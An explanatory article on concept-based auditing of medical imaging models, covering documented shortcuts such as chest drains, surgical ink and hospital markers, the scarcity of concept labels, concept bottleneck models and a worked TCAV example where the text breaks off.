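# Concept-based auditing of medical imaging models when labelled concept data is scarce

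## What is a concept audit, and why are concept labels scarce?

A concept audit tests how much a trained medical imaging model's output depends on image properties that a person can name. These properties, called concepts, include a chest drain on an X-ray, an ink mark beside a mole, or a network of pigment inside the mole. People run these audits because a model can reach high accuracy by using a cue that has little to do with the disease, and accuracy figures alone do not show this. An audit normally needs images labelled for each concept, and such labels are scarce in medicine.

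Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, is a much-studied example. It occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and it appears on an X-ray as a thin line where the lung's edge has come away from the ribs. Doctors may watch the patient or insert a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The drain also shows up on the X-ray, but it is part of the treatment, not the disease. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, stressed that a treated pneumothorax is usually benign, while an untreated one can kill. A model that mostly detects drains would therefore work best on patients who have already been treated and have the least need for it.

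### From pixels to a probability

A digital X-ray is a grid of brightness values. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) shrank their X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels, about 50,000 numbers per image, before feeding them to a neural network. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each combining the previous layer's numbers into new ones. The list of numbers a layer produces for an image is called the image's activation at that layer.

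The last layer computes a single score, the logit, from the final activation *a* as *z* = *w*·*a* + *b*, where the weights *w* and the offset *b* are learned in training. The logit can be any number, and the sigmoid function, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), maps it to a value between 0 and 1. For example, a logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of 2 becomes about 0.88.

The model's output looks like a probability, but training does not guarantee that it behaves like one. In a calibrated model, about 80% of the images that score near 0.8 show the disease. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, describe the outputs of the detectors they tested as uncalibrated scores, useful only for ranking images.

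Turning scores into decisions requires a threshold. Sensitivity is then the share of diseased images that the model flags, and specificity is the share of disease-free images that it does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC) does not require a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly picked diseased image scores higher than a randomly picked disease-free one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is a perfect ranking. Halving every score would not change the AUC, but it would make a well-calibrated model poorly calibrated.

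### Shortcuts, subgroup failures and the difference between encoding and relying

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't the medical sign the model is meant to use. A drain can become a shortcut for pneumothorax. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found one in 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test portion of ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The collection's labels add to the problem. Software extracted them from written reports, and *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some positive labels belong to images taken after treatment. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce error using any cue that predicts the label, and a drain is easier to detect than a faint line at the lung's edge.

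A subgroup failure is markedly worse performance for one group of patients or images than for others. Averages can easily hide it. Suppose a model detects 95% of pneumothoraces in patients with a chest drain and 50% in patients without one. If 80% of the cases have drains, overall sensitivity is 86%, even though the model misses half of the untreated cases. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured the same kind of masking in a hip-fracture model, where sensitivity was 0.981 overall but 0.900 on subtle fractures, which made up only 38 of 643 cases.

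A model's reliance on a shortcut can cause it to fail on a subgroup. Olesen and colleagues traced much of a performance gap between men and women in pneumothorax detection to drains, which are unevenly distributed between the sexes. A breakdown by sex would have exposed that gap but not its cause. If the records don't mention the affected group, the usual breakdown misses the failure. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) attributes this limitation to the breakdown's dependence on tabular data.

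Auditors also have to distinguish encoding from reliance. A model encodes a concept if one can read the concept off its activations. Auditors usually check this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations to tell images with drains from images without. A model relies on a concept if changing the concept changes the output. A model can encode a concept without relying on it. For example, a drain may shift the activation *a* in a direction that has no influence under the weights *w*, so the logit doesn't change. *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which presents skin photographs that dermatologists labelled for clinical concepts, also warns that a probe can perform well on a feature the model never uses.

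### What goes into an audit and what comes out

An audit requires a trained model, an auditing dataset and concept labels for at least some images. The auditing dataset contains the images used to examine the model, and it may differ from the training data. The example images that represent one concept form its concept set. Some methods also need the model's internal activations, and often its gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as a pixel or an activation changes.

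The simplest audit uses only the model's outputs. It compares the scores of images with and without drains, separately for patients who have a pneumothorax and patients who do not. If images with drains score higher in both groups, as Olesen and colleagues found, there is strong reason to suspect that the model relies on the drain. The comparison doesn't prove this, because patients with drains also differ from the rest in other ways. They may be sicker, for example, or have more wires on the chest. Other audits therefore change either the image, by adding or removing the drain, or the model's activations, by moving them along a direction that represents "drain" (a concept activation vector).

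A concept audit gives each concept a number for how strongly a given output depends on it. For example, Daneshjou and colleagues examined the mistakes of DeepDerm, a model that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. According to their method, visible small blood vessels, ulceration or fragile tissue would each have pushed the output for one misclassified malignant lesion towards the correct answer. Dermatologists associate all three signs with skin cancer, so the model's behaviour agreed with medical knowledge in this case. If the list had included ink marks or rulers, that would have been evidence of a shortcut.

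A saliency map, a more familiar tool than a concept audit, colours each pixel of one image by its influence on the model's output. On a pneumothorax film, the colour may gather at the upper outer edge of the chest, an area that contains the lung's edge, some ribs and quite possibly a drain. The map does not distinguish between them. Ullah, Zia and colleagues (2024), in *An inherently interpretable deep learning model for local explanations using visual concepts*, object that viewers have to infer the model's reasons from the pixels, and that people reach contradictory conclusions from similar maps. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026), in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, distinguish local explanations, which concern a single prediction, from global ones, which describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. A saliency map is local, whereas a concept audit can test whether drains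 raise pneumothorax scores in general.

### Building the concepts in

A developer can also design a model that must base its diagnosis on concepts, instead of auditing a finished one. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits the network in two. The first part, *g*, predicts a list of named concepts from the image *x*, and the second part, *f*, predicts the diagnosis from that list alone, so the output is *f*(*g*(*x*)). The paper's medical example grades arthritis on knee X-rays using ten concepts, including bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The bottleneck model was no less accurate than an ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.418 grades on a four-level severity scale, against 0.441 for the ordinary network.

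This kind of model is attractive because a user can correct it. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can overwrite the bone spur value, and the diagnosis updates. In a pneumothorax model, the developer could include "visible lung edge" in the concept list and leave out "drain".

That would not fully settle the question, because the part of the network that predicts "visible lung edge" could itself respond to drains if the two usually occur together in the training images. Testing its accuracy on similar images would not reveal this. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still show high concept accuracy on a skewed validation set.

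Concept bottleneck models also need many labels, because the original training scheme requires concept labels on the training images, and the knee collection has 36,369 entries. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) say that a task with *m* concepts multiplies the annotation cost by *m*. They surveyed 123 papers on these models published since 2020 and found that 72 used the same collection of bird photographs, while 15 used SkinCon, the most popular medical set.

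An audit of a finished model needs far less labelled data. Daneshjou and colleagues used 50 images with each concept and 50 without, after finding that the accuracy of their linear classifiers levelled off at about that number. Even 50 images are hard to collect for most medical concepts.

### Who labels, and how long it takes

Diagnosis labels are easy to get because hospitals write a report on every X-ray and software can search the text. Those reports seldom provide concept labels. Tang, Seah and colleagues (2021) point out in *CLiP, catheter and line position dataset* that reports are often incomplete descriptions of the image. Radiologists also have little reason to record details of no clinical interest. Someone, often a specialist, therefore has to look at the images again to label the concepts. In *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, Corbetta,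 Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025) contrast "striped" or "red", which anyone can label, with clinical features that are subtle and may need an expert to outline them pixel by pixel.

Rueckel and colleagues estimate that an experienced radiologist reads a chest X-ray in one to two minutes. At that rate, reading all of ChestX-ray14 once would take 1,900 to 3,700 hours, or roughly one to two years of full-time work. Spotting a drain is probably quicker than a full reading, and tracing a tube is probably slower. Careful labelling also needs several readers. In *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, three chest specialists with an average of 15 years' experience each judged 14 findings on only 420 X-rays, which comes to 17,640 judgements. *A novel abnormality annotation database for COVID-19 affected frontal lung X-rays* had six radiologists for 1,749 images and could assign only one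 reader to each image.

The table lists the main public datasets for skin lesions and for tubes on chest X-rays. Three of them contain dermoscopy images, which are photographs of the skin taken through a lit magnifying lens. The outlines for the 2018 challenge of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) come from *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection 2018* (Codella, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2019). Several of the drain labels come from *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023).

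| Set | Images | Concepts | Main limit for an audit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PH2 (dermoscopy) | 200 | 7 | Melanoma signs only, no dark skin | Daneshjou and colleagues |
| Derm7pt (dermoscopy and ordinary photographs) | 2,022 | 7 | Melanoma signs only, no dark skin | Skirzyński and colleagues |
| SkinCon (ordinary photographs) | 3,230 + 656 | 48 | 26 concepts have fewer than 50 images in the larger part | Daneshjou and colleagues |
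| ISIC 2018 (dermoscopy) | 2,594 | 5, outlined | One clinician provided the labels | Codella and colleagues |
| ChestX-ray14 drains, radiologist | 1,592 | 1 | Pneumothorax cases only | Cheplygina and colleagues |
| ChestX-ray14 drains, non-experts | 3,543 | 1 | Pneumothorax cases only | Cheplygina and colleagues |
| PadChest tubes, non-experts | 1,011 | 4 | Few images per tube type | Cheplygina and colleagues |
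| CheXpert drains, non-experts | 972 | 1 | Disputed images left out | Olesen and colleagues |
| CLiP (ChestX-ray14 tubes) | 30,083 | 3 tube types and their position | No chest drains | Tang and colleagues |

Some of these totals overstate how much labelled data is available. *Interpreting mechanisms of prediction for skin cancer diagnosis using multi-task learning* (2020) explains that Derm7pt's 2,022 images show only 1,011 cases, because each lesion appears once in an ordinary photograph and once under dermoscopy. ISIC 2018 is listed as having 12,970 outlines, exactly five per image, so the count must include blank ones for features an image lacks.

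### Four kinds of scarcity

"Too few labels" covers several different troubles, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The simplest form of scarcity is a shortage of images showing a given concept. The larger part of SkinCon has 2,139 photographs with reddened skin and five with the concept "blue". For an audit, the combinations of concept and diagnosis matter as much as the totals. Testing whether a chest drain causes false alarms requires images of patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax. Both sets of drain labels for ChestX-ray14 cover only pneumothorax cases, so more labels of the same kind would not help. For *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), two data science students labelled images from CheXpert, another large public chest X-ray collection, until they had 300 pneumothorax images with drains.

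A large labelled set can also cover the wrong concepts. CLiP took 43 clinically trained labellers and contains 17,999 hand-drawn tracings of breathing tubes, feeding tubes and central lines, but it can't be used to audit a model for chest drains. When Olesen and colleagues suspected that ECG wires influenced a different classifier, they had to label 400 images for wires themselves. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that labelling in advance protects only against problems that the person drawing up the list has thought of, and that new treatments can make the list obsolete.

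Some concept labels exist but are not very reliable. *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* (Kentley, Weber and colleagues, 2023) reports that 20 dermoscopy experts marked 31 features on 248 images, with five experts per image. Agreement was poor to moderate on all but seven features, even though the organisers had picked the images as clear examples. Merging related features into broader groups improved agreement unevenly. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.77 for blood vessels but only 0.30 for dots. Such disagreement may explain why the best entry in the ISIC 2018 contest to outline these kinds of features had an average overlap of 0.473 out of 1 with the reference outlines, though Kentley and colleagues attribute the low score more to the reliance on a single clinician.

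High agreement figures also need scrutiny. SkinCon's independent validators matched the original labels 94% of the time, but an average photograph in the set carries only about three of the 48 concepts. If that figure counts every tick-box, including those left blank, a validator who ticked nothing would also have scored about 94%.

Tubes are easier to label. Two members of Cheplygina's team, neither with medical training, labelled images and obtained a kappa of 0.72 for drains and 0.91 for tracheostomy tubes against the existing PadChest labels. However, estimates of how often drains appear still differ. The radiologist's labels show drains in 80% of ChestX-ray14's test pneumothoraces, while the non-expert labels give 49.5% for men and 42.8% for women. The two sets cover different images, so differences between patients may explain some of the gap, but Olesen and colleagues treat it as a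 reason for caution about the labels.

Finally, labelled images may be missing for some groups of patients. PH2 and Derm7pt contain no images of dark skin. SkinCon sought out diverse skin tones, but only about 13% of the photographs from its main source show the two darkest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, a scale based on how skin reacts to sunlight. If ulcers were spread evenly across skin types, SkinCon's 154 photographs of ulcers would include about 20 on dark skin, far fewer than the minimum of 50 set by Daneshjou and colleagues. An auditor could then test whether a model relies on ulceration in general, but would have too little data to test this for patients with dark skin, the group on which DeepDerm performs worst according to Daneshjou and colleagues' figures. An auditor cannot test this by age, sex or race at all, because neither of SkinCon's source collections recorded them.

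## Which shortcuts have been found in medical imaging models?

The best-documented shortcuts in medical imaging rely on traces of medical care, signs of where and how an image was made, and attributes of the patient. *RoentMod*, which presents a tool for editing chest X-rays, divides the causes of shortcuts in nearly the same way. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023), in *"Shortcuts" Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence*, sort them by the stage of development at which they enter, from data collection to the display of results. The type of cue matters more to an auditor because it largely determines whether anyone can collect example images of it. The best-known cases date from 2018 to 2022 and involve convolutional neural networks, then the standard kind of image classifier. There is less evidence on newer models.

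### Traces of care

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the chest drain shortcut when a radiologist reviewed the mistakes of an existing network trained on ChestX-ray14 and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. A radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall AUC of 0.87 closely matched the published result for this kind of model and did not reveal this gap.

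That gap could have other causes. For example, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that the cases with drains also had more reliable labels. Olesen and colleagues found higher scores for images with drains whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax, which is better evidence of reliance on drains. The pattern held for both sexes. They also studied ECG wires in relation to atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, and *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) cites this work as a second case of a device acting as a shortcut.

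Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find the drain problem without drain labels. They grouped the test pneumothorax cases by how similar the model's activations were, then compared a group in which the model made many errors with one in which it made few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group, so a person comparing the two groups would probably have noticed the difference. The same procedure failed on X-rays of bones and joints, where metal implants appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other.

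Surgical ink provides the cleanest evidence of a shortcut, because researchers could add it to real skin. Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) compared photographs of the same 130 lesions, 23 of them melanomas, with and without ink. The network it tested had been approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images. Ink lowered the network's specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%, raising false alarms among the 107 benign lesions from 17 to 58. Each lesion served as its own comparison, so differences between patients cannot explain the change.

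The AUC fell much less, from 0.969 to 0.922. Ink raised the melanoma scores of lesions generally, so their ranking changed little, but the fixed threshold stopped working. The AUC alone therefore understates the problem. When the researchers cropped out the ink, specificity rose to 97.2%, higher than for the unmarked photographs, so something else around the lesion, or the tighter framing, probably influenced the model too. The researchers suggest that ink may have been more common beside melanomas in the training images.

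Coloured patches, which photographers use to calibrate colour, push skin models towards benign predictions. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) found the patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images from the ISIC archive and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. Their classifier's specificity was 0.750 on the whole test set but 0.537 on images without patches. When they pasted patches into 361 images of malignant lesions, its sensitivity dropped from 0.886 to 0.191.

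The shortcut explains only part of that drop. Nauta and colleagues retrained the classifier after digitally painting skin over the patches in the training images, so it could not learn to link patches with benign lesions. Pasting in patches still cut the retrained model's sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512. Filling the same areas with artificial skin had little effect, so the patches were not hiding anything important. More likely, the model responded badly to patches because its training images contained none.

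### Hospitals, scanners and image processing

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. According to the labels, 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the source of ChestX-ray14. A model trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

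The AUC of 0.931 on the pooled images is misleading. The same model scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Pooling raises the AUC because most pairs of an image with pneumonia and an image without it then come from different hospitals, and a model can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues ranked the pooled images by hospital alone and got an AUC of 0.861.

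The researchers also tested whether training on such data makes a model use the hospital to predict pneumonia. They assembled several groups of 20,000 patients, each with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model scored 0.739 on the hospitals it was trained on and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there had pneumonia, but the experiment is still strong evidence because the researchers changed only the link between hospital and disease.

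It was harder to determine which image features revealed the hospital. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heat maps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark left or right. Removing the tokens would not have helped much, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Within Mount Sinai, another network separated emergency X-rays from ward X-rays without error. The team later discovered that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that one of them stored its images with black and white reversed.

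Developers of early COVID-19 detectors often took all the positive images from one source and all the negative ones from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a detector, using 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and negative ones from ChestX-ray14. The model lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from a hospital region in Spain. A model trained on the Spanish images, where both classes came from the same region, showed a similar drop when tested on the first dataset. Simpler networks did no better, and neither did stricter labels that counted only cases with visible signs of COVID-19.

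DeGrave and colleagues first looked for the cues with saliency maps, which often highlighted left/right markers, image edges and shoulders. They then edited images to check whether these features affected the model's output. In one pair, they swapped the markers of a COVID-19 image and a COVID-free one, which raised the COVID-free image's logit by 13.85. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so the swap multiplied the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random, same-sized patches had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image raised the logit by 6.57.

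Their results also suggest that testing a model at another hospital, the usual safeguard, may not reveal shortcuts. Networks could identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in images from hospitals not used in training. A COVID-19 detector that relied on either cue could therefore stay accurate at a new hospital if the cue was also correlated with the disease there.

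Some acquisition cues, such as sharpness and contrast, have no specific location in an image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one such property, to test whether it separates COVID-19 images from the rest. The properties did so in COVIDx, an open collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This result rules out only these shortcuts in the three collections. One of the three, BIMCV, also supplied the COVID-19 images for DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish dataset.

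A team at Dartmouth used a deliberately absurd task to show how well a model can predict using such cues. A small standard network predicted from knee X-rays whether people drank beer, with an AUC of 0.73, and whether they ate refried beans, with an AUC of 0.63, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US research project with several clinical centres. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024) reports that members of the team had already predicted the centre from the X-ray with over 95% accuracy and had found that patients differed considerably between centres. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that blocking a cue did little good because the models then learned another, and that a model could even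 identify the year of the X-ray.

An AUC of 0.63 is weak, and some of the signal may have come from sex, age or body size, which may well correlate with beer drinking. The researchers also caution that a model that can learn a cue does not necessarily use it when trained for another task. The study is still a useful warning against treating a moderately good AUC as proof that an image contains medical information about the question.

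### Patient attributes

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists had widely assumed to be almost impossible. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays and remained accurate on datasets from other hospitals.

The researchers then searched for the cue but could not isolate it. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses alone gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together gave only 0.65. In most cases, predictions from a ninth of the image were almost as accurate as those from the whole. Predictions also stayed accurate on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. However, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75,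 so disease may matter more than the other tests suggest.

In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasound videos but predicted race poorly, and what success they had with race seemed to come from known confounders. The X-ray finding may therefore not extend to every type of scan.

Both studies are about what a network can be trained to read from an image, and neither tested whether a diagnostic model uses race. Gichoya and colleagues say they did not establish any new disparities in performance, yet they also write that models "appear to make use of this capability", which goes beyond their experiments. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, sets a better standard. It says that stronger evidence of a shortcut requires changing the cue, breaking its link with the label,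 or comparing the same anatomy under different imaging conditions.

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, experimented with the correlation between cue and label in three datasets and found that a model's reliance on the shortcut depended on how strong that correlation was in training. In one dataset, the models had to detect fluid around the lungs on CheXpert images, with the patient's sex as the confounder. The same network design could therefore use a patient's sex after training at one hospital and largely ignore it after training at another, so an audit of one trained model is weak evidence about others.

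### Current models

Newer architectures do not seem to prevent shortcut learning. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) compared a convolutional network with a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on breast MRI scans from a collection of more than 900 patients. The researchers arranged the training data so that all slices with tumours came from scanners of one magnetic field strength and all slices without tumours came from scanners of another. Scans from the two kinds of scanner look alike to a human viewer. Both networks scored 0.99 on validation data arranged in the same way, but on ordinary test data the convolutional network scored 0.52 and the transformer 0.55, little better than guessing.

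Won and colleagues created the correlation on purpose, so their result shows what the networks are susceptible to, not how often such shortcuts occur in practice. They tried more than 100 features, and most of those they report lowered accuracy far less. Networks trained with tumour images only from white patients and tumour-free images only from Asian patients still reached a test accuracy of 0.71 to 0.72, compared with 0.77 or more for networks trained on randomly chosen patients. Even a perfect correlation evidently did not cause a large drop in accuracy unless the cue was also easy for the network to pick up.

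Vision-language models can classify an image by comparing it with a phrase such as "pneumothorax", without training on a labelled pneumothorax set. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) notes that several of these models showed a similar gap between cases with and without drains, which suggests that they are also prone to the drain shortcut. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* reports that performance collapsed on particular findings, a serious weakness that nobody has traced to a shortcut. The main result held up on a set in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax.

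Most evidence on foundation models, large networks that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks, is about what information they encode. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* reports that foundation models for chest X-rays can encode demographic information and can perform differently across groups of patients. Whether encoding this information causes the differences in performance is still an open question.

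*Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a review by Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, concludes that most machine learning studies in medical imaging neither report nor test for shortcuts. It is therefore impossible to say how common shortcuts are. The review covered 173 papers from 2010 to 2024 and analysed 37 in detail. These numbers reflect how the reviewers selected papers, so 37 out of 173 is not the share of studies that tested for shortcuts. The Clever Hans effect is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

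Tests for shortcuts can miss them. *Mask of Truth* covered different parts of medical images and measured how well networks still performed. The results gave strong evidence of shortcuts on chest X-rays. For glaucoma, an eye disease, the performance figures showed no sign of a shortcut, but the researchers warn that a network may look at the right part of the eye and still use the wrong feature there.

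### Which cues can an auditor name?

A concept audit needs a name and example images for each cue. The table sorts the cases by how easily an auditor could supply both.

| Cue | Where it appears | How researchers found or tested it | Source of labelled examples | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest drain | Visible object | A radiologist reviewed errors | People looking at images | Oakden-Rayner and colleagues |
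| Surgical ink | Visible, beside the lesion | Photographs with and without ink | People looking at images, or adding ink | *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* |
| Coloured patches | Visible object | Pasting patches in and painting them out | People, or colour-detecting software | Nauta and colleagues |
| Left/right markers, shoulder position | Visible, mostly near the edges | Saliency maps, then image edits | People looking at images | DeGrave and colleagues |
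| Sharpness, contrast | Whole image | Networks that look for one property | Measurement by software | *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* |
| Hospital | Most regions of the image | Tests elsewhere, varied disease rates | Hospital records | Zech and colleagues |
| MRI field strength | Whole image, invisible to people | Deliberately skewed training data | Scanner records | Won and colleagues |
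| Race (encoded, use not shown) | No particular region, invisible to radiologists | Networks trained to predict it | Patient records, if they include it | Gichoya and colleagues |
| Whatever remained after blocking known cues in knee X-rays | Unknown | An implausible prediction task | None | Dartmouth Health |

Drains, ink, patches and markers suit a concept audit best because anyone who knows what they look like, specialist or not, can find examples. It is harder to think of shortcuts before the audit. An auditor might have listed drains, but probably not reversed brightness in one department.

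People can't recognise hospital, field strength or race by looking at an image, but records can supply these labels, which is far cheaper than having a dermatologist label images. However, the labelled examples differ in several ways at once. Images from Mount Sinai and NIH differ in their markers and processing, and also in how many show pneumonia, so a concept set called "Mount Sinai" would partly represent pneumonia. If an audit found that the model responded to this concept, the developers would not know whether the model was using a shortcut or what to remove.

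A fixed list of concepts doesn't help find unnamed cues. If an audit using one finds nothing, that means only that the listed concepts had little influence. Grouping images by their activations, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did, needs no list but may still miss such cues. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* points out that training pushes networks to discard irrelevant variation in the images, so differences in image quality that cause errors may barely show in the activations.

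Another option is to find the cue first and name it afterwards. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes an attempt on the CheXpert dataset with RAD-DINO, a foundation model for chest X-rays. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. From 12,288 features they kept the 120 that best separated images with a pneumothorax from images without one. A language model then scored how spurious each feature was, without access to any drain labels. In one version, the researchers asked it to look for tubes, drains and lines. In the other, they asked only whether a feature marked something that was not itself evidence of a pneumothorax, so nobody had to think of drains in advance. This still depends on the language model recognising what a feature represents.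 A drain is easy to describe, but a feature that tracks the field strength of an MRI scanner would probably be hard to identify.

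## How do concept activation vectors test a trained model?

TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, is a widely used way to test a model for a concept that an auditor can name and has some example images of. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, designed it for trained models, so it requires no retraining. TCAV estimates the direction in which a layer's activations shift when the concept is present, then checks whether a small step in that direction would raise the score for a diagnosis.

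Only the example images need concept labels. The images on which the auditor tests the model need just a diagnosis.

### The procedure

The auditor first picks a layer *l*, which splits the network into two parts. The first, *f*, turns an image *x* into an activation *f*(*x*), and the second, *h*, turns that activation into the logit for a class *k*, such as pneumothorax. In a convolutional network, the activation is a grid with many numbers at each position. Kim and colleagues flatten the grid into a long list, while *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) averages over positions, which shortens the list but discards where in the image the concept appeared.

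Next, the auditor collects a concept set and a set of random images chosen without regard to the concept. For a drain audit, the random images should be chest X-rays too. If they were ordinary photographs, the method would mostly pick up the difference between X-rays and photographs.

A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is the set of activations *a* where *v*·*a* + *c* = 0, and *v* is perpendicular to it. The concept activation vector (CAV) is *v* scaled to length 1 and pointing towards the concept images. If the classifier can't separate held-out images, the CAV probably doesn't represent the concept. Kim and colleagues also sort new images by how closely their activations match the CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first. An auditor could sort X-rays by a "drain" vector and check whether the top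 ones show drains or some other device.

The sensitivity of one image to the concept is the directional derivative of the logit along the CAV, which the auditor computes from the gradient ∇*h*:

*S*(*x*) = lim(ε→0) [*h*(*f*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*(*f*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*))·*v*

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this derivative is positive:

TCAV = (number of images in class *k* with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of images in class *k*)

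A score near 1 means that a step towards the concept raises the logit for nearly all images of the class, and a score near 0.5 means that the step has no consistent effect. A score near 0 usually means that the step lowers the logit for nearly all images, but a model that did not use the concept at all would also score 0, because a derivative of exactly zero does not count as positive.

### Comparing the score with chance

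Any two sets of images yield a CAV, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore keep the concept set, swap in a new batch of random images and repeat the procedure, typically 500 times. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5, and discard concepts for which the difference is not significant. For *R* runs with mean *T* and standard deviation *s*, the test statistic is *t* = (*T* − 0.5)/(*s*/√*R*).

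A concept can pass this test with a mean score close to 0.5. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.27, a mean of 0.53 is significant. The runs also share the same concept images, so even a meaningless concept can pass. If someone picked 30 X-rays at random and called them a concept, their average activation would differ slightly from that of other X-rays, and in the same way in every run. The scores could then fall consistently on one side of 0.5.

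To guard against chance results, an auditor can score several random sets, each as large as the concept set, as if they were concepts. The spread of their scores shows how extreme a score can get by chance, and the real concept should score outside that range. The average of the random scores isn't much use alone. When each random set and the set it is compared with come from the same pool, the average is about 0.5 whatever the model does, because swapping the two sets reverses the CAV and turns a score of 0.8 into 0.2.

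### A worked example

Suppose a layer produces only two numbers per image. The average activation is (3, 1) for images with the concept and (1, 1) for random images. The difference is (2, 0), and dividing it by its length gives the unit CAV (1, 0). Using this difference is a simpler variant of the method than training a classifier, and many auditors now prefer it.

The auditor then computes the gradient of the pneumothorax logit for four pneumothorax images.

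| Image | Gradient | Derivative along (1, 0) | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.8 | Yes |
| B | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.5 | Yes |
| C | (−0.1, 0.6) | −0.1 | No |
| D | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.3 | Yes |

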